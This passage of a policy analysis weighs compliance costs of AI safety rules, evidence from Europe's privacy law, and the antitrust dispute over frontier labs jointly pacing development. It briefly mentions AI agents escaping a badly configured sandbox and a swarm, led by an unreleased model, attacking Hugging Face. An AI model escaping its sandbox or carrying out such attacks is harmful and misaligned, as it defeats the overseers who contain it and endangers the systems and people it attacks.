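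One estimate puts the cost of compliance for a model trained with 10^24 operations at about €820,000. This assumes €362,500 for five extra employees to spend three months on internal tests at San Francisco salaries, about €101,000 for outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, longer tests and a more expensive outside evaluation raise the total to about €1.4 million. But the investment needed to build the model rises from €61 million to €2 billion, so compliance falls from 1.34% of the investment to 0.07%.

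The Future Society concluded that these costs were negligible and called for stricter rules. Its figures are useful, but several of its choices may lead it to understate the burden on a small developer.

- It assumed that the developer buys all its chips, which makes the investment large. It put the investment behind GPT-4 at €457 million, whereas the training run alone cost about $41 million, according to an estimate quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Compared with the training run, compliance would cost between 2% and 3% instead of 0.22%.
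- It assumed that every developer spends €41 million a year on staff, a figure based on OpenAI's accounts. If a start-up training the smallest model spent €5 million, compliance would take 3.4% of its investment.
- Its price for outside evaluation is well below what Brundage and colleagues later estimated for even a limited audit.
- It counted only the work the law would add for companies that already had red teams.

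The last of these assumptions matters most for entrenchment, because a newcomer may have no red team to add to. Miles Brundage makes the same assumption in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. He estimated that a big company would need at most one more programme manager, one more lawyer and one more engineer to follow the draft's rules on systemic risk, provided it was already taking reasonable steps to manage major risks. Most of the relevant companies had promised to take such steps. Complying with the law therefore costs them little, partly because they have already paid for their voluntary commitments, while a company starting from nothing has to pay for both.

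Brundage found one exception, which shows that a single badly chosen target can cost more than the rest of a rule. For the highest-risk models, the draft called for companies to spend 75% as many engineering hours on drawing out a model's dangerous abilities in tests as on their largest project unrelated to safety. He calculated that a company would have to nearly double its engineering staff or sharply cut its other work, and he urged the drafters to drop the target.

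Other estimates are weaker or cover something else. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* suggests that official figures are too low. It cites an official estimate of 333 hours for complying with a proposed federal reporting rule, then gives first-year estimates from three chatbots, ranging from 280 to 1,140 hours. The chatbot estimates are guesses, not measurements, and one of them is below the official figure.

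Germany's statistical office estimated in 2024 that bringing a "high-risk" system into compliance with the AI Act would cost roughly $600,000, plus another $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, whatever their size. For a start-up with $2 million in revenue, the first-year cost would be 30% of revenue or more. Ordinary product rules may therefore burden small companies more than rules about frontier models do.

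### The same bill for three developers

The next table combines The Future Society's cost figures for internal tests and documentation with the cost of an outside audit. It assumes the audit costs $1 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect for a moderately thorough one. The revenues are hypothetical, the investment figures come from The Future Society, and the table treats one euro as one dollar.

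| | Leading laboratory | Mid-sized developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing operations used in training | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| Investment in the model | $2 billion | $234 million | $61 million |
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $500 million | $20 million |
| Tests, documents and audit | $2.0 million | $1.8 million | $1.7 million |
| Share of investment | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| Share of revenue | 0.01% | 0.4% | 9% |

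The start-up's compliance costs are high relative to its revenue, as the theory of fixed costs predicts, but much lower relative to its spending on the model. A company that can raise $61 million from investors can probably raise another $1.7 million. A start-up that spends $1 million adapting an existing model would find the costs harder to meet if its customers wanted the same audit. None of the three state laws would require the start-up in the table to incur any of these costs, and its model is below the European threshold for systemic risk.

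These figures leave out some of the most expensive precautions, such as protecting model weights against theft, building sealed test environments and delaying a release. They also leave out monitoring like OpenAI's, which needs about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. Because that cost grows with use, a small developer that monitored its models the same way would pay about the same proportion as OpenAI, apart from any discount OpenAI gets on computing power. A large company's largest cost may therefore give it little advantage over a small one.

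### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Cost estimates cannot show how a market responds. The closest measured case is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted the use of personal data since 25 May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Economists have studied its effect on the markets for website technology and mobile apps.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites use for advertising, visitor statistics, video and similar services. They used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites, making the visits appear to come from France, and recorded which vendors' domains each page contacted. They did this just before the GDPR took effect and 13 more times by early December.

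Within a week, the average site had cut its number of vendors by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites tended to keep the biggest vendors. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google. Concentration was measured by the sum of vendors' squared percentage market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many small firms. This index rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. In advertising it rose by 25%. Without Google and Facebook it would have fallen by 6%.

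By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and the overall concentration index were both back to about where they had started, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. One possible reason is that regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites learned that they could go back to their old vendors. Another is that websites' use of vendors had been growing for years, which may have hidden a lasting effect of the law. Johnson and colleagues, who published the study in *Management Science* in 2023, had no unaffected group of websites for comparison because sites outside Europe also changed their behaviour, so they trust the result for the first week more than the later ones.

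*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found much larger and longer-lasting effects. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third in 2018. The number of new apps fell by 47% after GDPR took effect and was still low in 2020. The apps that left accounted for only 3.3% of total use on average, so few people would have missed them. The missing new apps were probably a greater loss, because the number of newcomers that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as entry overall. Developers evidently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, and the law discouraged future successes as well as failures.

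In a 2022 reply, researchers at the University of Oxford dispute the figure for exits. Google had begun removing outdated apps from its store at about the same time, and more than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies but dated the relevant changes to long before or long after the law. They also found that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely as other apps to leave within a quarter, but Google could have caused the same effect by removing apps that broke its privacy rules.

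The Oxford researchers' objection seriously weakens the claim about exits, but it weakens the claim about entry less. The number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. Entry began to fall on both stores before the law took effect, possibly because developers anticipated the law or because the app market had matured.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. 85% complained of administrative burdens and 48% of additional costs. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the market, so it may understate the burden. But developers who dislike a law may blame it for an app that would have failed anyway.

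### How far the privacy law resembles an AI pledge

The GDPR covers any business that handles Europeans' personal data, even one person with a single app. The Accord covers six of the richest companies in the world, and the state laws exempt most small developers. The GDPR could therefore drive out small firms by raising their costs directly, whereas an AI pledge at first raises only the signatories' costs. An audit costs a developer money without taking away its source of income, but the GDPR also restricted something that many apps sold. Among the surveyed developers who relied on advertising, 38% said their revenue had fallen.

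The comparison with AI works best for business customers. Websites were legally responsible for the vendors they used, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors for their better products or better compliance. A hospital or bank could likewise prefer a large AI supplier, even if no law required the supplier to be audited. In this respect, the study supports the concern that safety expectations favour well-known companies.

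But websites risked a large fine. Those with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than those with mostly European visitors, perhaps because the fine depended on their worldwide revenue and Europe brought them little of it. Customers face no fine for buying from a developer that has not signed the Accord. If the effect on most vendors faded within about six months when regulators did not enforce a binding law, a pledge without penalties would probably have a weaker effect, unless insurers or courts gave customers a reason to care about it.

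### A market that was concentrated from the start

Frontier AI was already concentrated before safety measures could have had much effect. In December 2023, The Future Society counted ten models worldwide trained with more than 10^24 operations. The private companies behind them were Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only OpenAI, and possibly Inflection, had passed 10^25. Companies had signed the first White House pledges five months earlier, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

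The cost of computing explains market concentration much better than the cost of safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* quotes estimates that the training run cost $50,000 for GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4, an increase of about 800 times over three generations. In 2024 Amodei predicted that training a frontier model would soon cost about $1 billion, and the next generation about $10 billion. Chips and other hardware make up about 90% of The Future Society's estimate for GPT-4 and 97% of its estimate for a model trained with 10^26 operations.

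Access to capital has the same effect. The $81 billion that Anthropic raised in November 2026 is about 40,000 times the cost of the leading laboratory's tests, documents and audit in the table above. Skipping an audit would do little to help a start-up that cannot compete with Anthropic for chips.

New companies have nevertheless joined the leading group since the first pledges. Of the six companies on The Future Society's 2023 list, only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute scored in July 2026. The two organisations chose companies for different reasons, so a company missing from one list may still have been an important developer. xAI had not signed the 2023 pledges, but three years later it was prominent enough for its chief executive to sign the Accord at the White House. The institute also scored DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, although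 they had no published safety framework in mid-2026.

The leading labs also seem close to one another. Google claimed the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro two years after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Amodei puts the American companies only a few months apart. He had a reason to stress how close his rivals were, because a narrow lead helps to justify a short pause. But if the lead changes often, there is probably no barrier protecting any one leader.

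A few rich companies can compete with each other while everyone else faces a high barrier to entry. Developers of open-weight models and others with less money may have a better chance of following the frontier than of leading it. If Ball is right that the cost of a given capability falls about tenfold in a year, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' training budget should match their current models about a year late. Safety expectations would entrench the leaders if they lengthened that delay, for example because customers refused to buy from a follower until it had completed a lengthy audit. A list of leading companies doesn't show how long the delay is or who owns the computing power.

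### Small and open developers

Small developers complain more often that AI safety rules do not suit them than that the rules are expensive. Mistral's objection to the Future of Life Institute's index is one example, and Ball's point that open-weight developers often cannot monitor their users is another. A requirement that a company cannot meet however much it spends is a more serious barrier than an audit fee, and a discount would not remove it. Brundage also worries that small businesses may struggle to understand a code as long as Europe's. He suggests that outside assessors could work inside a company for a week every few months and report on its compliance, which would spare a small company much of the paperwork.

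The usual reply is that the rules exempt these developers. The two state laws exempt them through thresholds, and the draft European code did so through its targets. For example, its target for exploratory safety research was 10% of research hours for large companies, but zero for small companies and for those that release only open-source models.

Brundage thinks such exemptions can go too far. Under the draft, a company would have needed staff to red-team a dangerous model if it offered the model through its own servers, but not if it released the model openly. He considers this backwards, because a company can still stop a misused model on its own servers but not one it has released openly. An exemption that protects small and open developers from entrenchment can therefore increase risk.

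An exemption can also discourage a company from growing past the threshold. This is probably a minor problem at $500 million in revenue, where tests, documents and an audit would cost the mid-sized developer in the table 0.4% of its revenue. Customers can still insist on an audit of an exempt company, which is a more serious limitation.

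## Agreements among competing labs and the antitrust dispute

A lab that delays its next model may fall behind its rivals. The leading labs can avoid this by all delaying together, but customers then wait longer for better products and can't get them elsewhere. Suppose three labs each spend $10 billion on a new model every 12 months, then agree to do so every 18 months instead. Safety researchers get six more months per model, and each lab's spending falls to about $6.7 billion a year. The agreement could make AI safer and the labs richer, and no one could tell from its text which of the two they wanted. It would also be an agreement among competitors to limit output, which antitrust law exists to prevent.

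### The proposal to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed on 12 September that frontier developers slow the growth of their models' capabilities without stopping training. He feared that AI was speeding up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast. Amodei argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

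His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer admits them. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress".
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

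The antitrust dispute is about coordination among developers. The law firm Holland & Knight suggests that labs might agree on checkpoints, so that a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to pass alignment tests before further development. They might also agree to limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei admitted that some coordination would be legally difficult. He asked the government to mediate or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the waiver as permission to discuss joint limits on pace. That permission would not by itself make a resulting agreement legal, and talks that could not lead to an agreement would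 not slow development.

Before the essay appeared, *Coordinated Pausing* had set out four versions of a joint pause, ranging from a voluntary one that relies on public pressure to a legal duty to stop when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It had also identified antitrust law as an obstacle.

Altman agreed with Amodei within hours, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him as saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face attack, because an unreleased model led it. At the White House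 later that month, Zuckerberg stressed that each company is responsible for its own products. PYMNTS reports that some smaller technology companies doubted the waiver because it might strengthen the largest firms.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told Amodei and Altman to slow down without an antitrust waiver. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down whenever they liked because they were a duopoly with a widening lead. He thought they also had selfish reasons to do so, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge liability and customers prefer predictable models.

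### What American law would probably allow

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab that delays a model on its own has made no agreement, so Section 1 did not prohibit the pauses of 2026. Some agreements among competitors, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

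| What the labs do | Example | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Share technical threat information | One lab tells the others how its agents escaped a sandbox | Lawful if they keep commercial plans out of it |
| Set a common test | They design one test of whether a model can help make biological weapons | Rule of reason; usually lawful if each lab decides what to do with its results |
| Agree not to release | They promise to withhold any model that fails the test | Serious risk, even with a good safety reason |
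| Agree to slow training | They accept the same limit on computing power | Highest risk; a court could find it illegal per se |

Sharing threat information is the easiest case because the Justice Department and the FTC addressed something similar in a 2014 statement on cybersecurity. According to Mondaq, the agencies considered properly designed sharing unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant technical material, such as the signature of an attack or a defence against it, not prices, output or strategic plans. AI labs may find it harder to separate technical information from competitive information, because competitors could learn how good an unreleased model is from a full warning about what it can do.

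A common test can benefit competition, for instance by letting customers compare models. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, which includes some testing. Partners who promptly notify the government also face only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit, instead of the usual triple damages. But the labs could still misuse a test, for example by designing one that only a model running on its developer's own servers could pass.

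An agreement to withhold models that fail is much riskier, because the labs would be deciding together what customers may buy. They would presumably defend it on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. The labs could argue that their agreement was narrower, since it set a minimum quality and left them free to compete above it. Their legal risk would be lower if an independent body published the results and each lab decided for itself whether to release its model.

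A joint limit on training looks most like a plain restriction of output. The joint-research statute would help little because its definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a joint promise to fund safety research while each lab sets its own timetable, the second of which a court would view much more favorably. The labs might reply that pacing makes models more reliable and that better quality benefits competition. This is their best argument, but Sacks's answer is that a lab can make its own models more reliable without its rivals' consent.

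Government mediation would not necessarily protect them either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies pointed out that federal officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity without authority from Congress. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly on standards, and the White House's approval may not shield the agreements they make there from antitrust law.

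### The enforcers and the lawsuit

Present and former enforcers have mostly been sceptical of an exemption. Mondaq quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought labs could cooperate on safety under existing law and offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. His department is reportedly considering new guidance. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing laws deal with dangerous products and make no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

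These reassurances cover sharing information and perhaps testing. None of the four endorsed a joint slowdown, and Kanter came close to rejecting one when he remarked that companies need not coordinate.

Private plaintiffs can sue even when the agencies do not object. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) of agreeing to slow development, which they say makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's refusal to wait for one.

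The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and four executives who share an opinion in public haven't necessarily made one. A court can infer an agreement if one competitor openly invites the others to act together and they then do so. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it attributed the shelving to the model's test results. Musk's remark about research suggests that he had not agreed to slow it.

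Tom's Hardware reports that the plaintiffs say the coordination began in July, when a statement described the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That wording comes from an open letter by 1,224 employees of frontier developers, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The employees asked the American government to support tools for slowing development later, and did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, so the letter is weak evidence of a deal between the companies.

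The court had not certified a class by early October (Levine, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, 2026). In what appears to be the same case, a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 16 November 2026). That ruling is procedural and doesn't decide whether the companies agreed to anything.

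### When carmakers agreed not to do better

Competitors can also use technical cooperation to limit how much they protect the public. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue can make the exhaust cleaner, but it requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had agreed on tank sizes, the distance between refills and expected AdBlue consumption at technical meetings from 2009 to 2014. Each could then be confident that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

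The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The offence did not require any car to break the legal emissions limit. The Commission accepted some of the cooperation, namely a common design for the AdBlue filler neck, shared quality standards for the fluid and joint work on dosing software. The American government brought a similar case against its own carmakers in 1969 over pollution-control equipment, and they settled without a trial.

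AI labs could do the same with monitoring. Their engineers could meet to write a standard and agree that monitoring should use a twentieth as much computing power as the models being monitored, instead of the fifth that OpenAI's new system needs. Every lab would save money, none would look careless beside the others, and they could present the result as an industry safety standard. The carmakers' case is a stronger warning about joint safety standards than about slowing down, because the carmakers agreed to limit a precaution, whereas labs that slowed development would limit the capability that creates the danger.

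### Does fear of the law prevent useful cooperation?

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* describes labs' fear of antitrust law. Lawfare has published proposals to ease that fear through clearer rules and safe harbours, which protect defined conduct from legal penalties. There is little evidence that the fear has stopped particular projects, partly because companies rarely disclose meetings they skipped on legal advice. It has not prevented all cooperation, since the Frontier Model Forum already circulates information on risks among competitors.

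Antitrust law could still prevent some agreements. Suppose a joint test is worth $10 million to a lab, and its lawyers see a 2% chance of losing a suit over $600 million in damages. Tripled damages would make the expected loss $36 million, so the lab stays out. If the joint-research statute limits its liability to actual damages, the expected loss is $12 million, still more than the test is worth. If agency guidance also halves the chance of losing, the expected loss falls to $6 million and the lab takes part. Guidance doesn't bind courts, but Mondaq notes that it can persuade them.

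Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred this solution. They rejected a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance or prompt replies to companies' questions. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts, but it does not usually ask for less protection for business. One expert cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

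The case against an exemption is persuasive for sharing information about threats and building tests. It is weaker for pacing, because guidance can only explain what the law already allows. Pacing needs no exemption only if a joint slowdown is already legal, which is doubtful, or if each lab can slow down enough alone, as Sacks believes. Even if he is right that two companies have a widening lead over everyone else, whichever one slows down still has to worry about the other. Lawfare quotes a leading company that expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The pauses that labs made alone in 2026 lasted weeks, while Amodei hoped to gain a year or two.

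Antitrust courts also may not be able to consider the danger a pacing agreement is meant to reduce. They can weigh better or cheaper products against lost competition, but another of the Chamber's experts doubted that they may weigh other public benefits at all. An agreement that protected millions of people who never buy AI could therefore still fail in court. If society wants to accept less competition in exchange for that protection, Congress is better placed to make the decision than a judge or the labs.

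### Limits that would answer each side

A narrow waiver could cover vulnerabilities, incidents and test methods but exclude prices, customers and release dates. Standards should be minimums, with labs free to exceed them and to publicise doing so, which would guard against a repeat of the AdBlue meetings. If the waiver covered the pace of development at all, it could apply only while a model had a specified dangerous capability and lacked a specified safeguard, and it could expire on a fixed date. Congress could also require less restrictive remedies first. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) questions whether stopping agents from escaping a badly configured sandbox requires a global agreement on speed, when certified test environments, prompt incident reports and full liability might be enough. Those measures would have dealt with much of what went wrong in July,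 but they would do less about AI that improves itself faster than researchers can study it, which was Amodei's other reason for slowing down.

It is harder to settle which companies an agreement should include. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that burdensome rules would strangle new companies while protecting Anthropic. Amodei had answered a similar charge in a post in August. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. In the full post, reproduced by The Code, he wrote that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would restrain only the very best models and leave alone companies that are catching up.

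On those terms, pacing would weaken the leaders' position, at least until the followers caught up. But then more companies would be at the frontier, and in most of the race models more competitors mean more danger. The limits would have to cover each newcomer as it arrived, so newcomers would need a say in them beforehand. An open invitation to join would help, as would a rule that nobody outside the group has to follow its decisions unless a legislature requires it. Chinese developers would remain outside in any case. China Daily, quoted in Tom's Hardware, described the plan as a club with "membership rules" drafted before the guest list.

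A government lawyer could attend every meeting, with the power to end it, and the labs could publish what they agreed. Someone independent would also have to verify that each lab kept to the agreed pace, or the most secretive lab would gain an advantage. Sacks claims that METR is too closely connected with Anthropic's investors and staff for this job. A public body could choose the evaluators to meet that objection. But the present administration is unlikely to supervise a slowdown, since Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

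In November Amodei shifted his emphasis to legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that one of his five proposed rules would let authorities block the training or use of a model if its capabilities had passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. State agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests, states could pass stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied.

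A limit that the government sets and enforces largely avoids the antitrust problem because it is not an agreement among competitors, and American law generally lets competitors lobby for one together. It could still entrench incumbents. Il Foglio sees Amodei's call for mandatory embedded evaluators as a way of raising rivals' costs, and a legal speed limit could have the same effect. That would depend on details such as where the threshold was and how long a trailing lab had to wait for its test.
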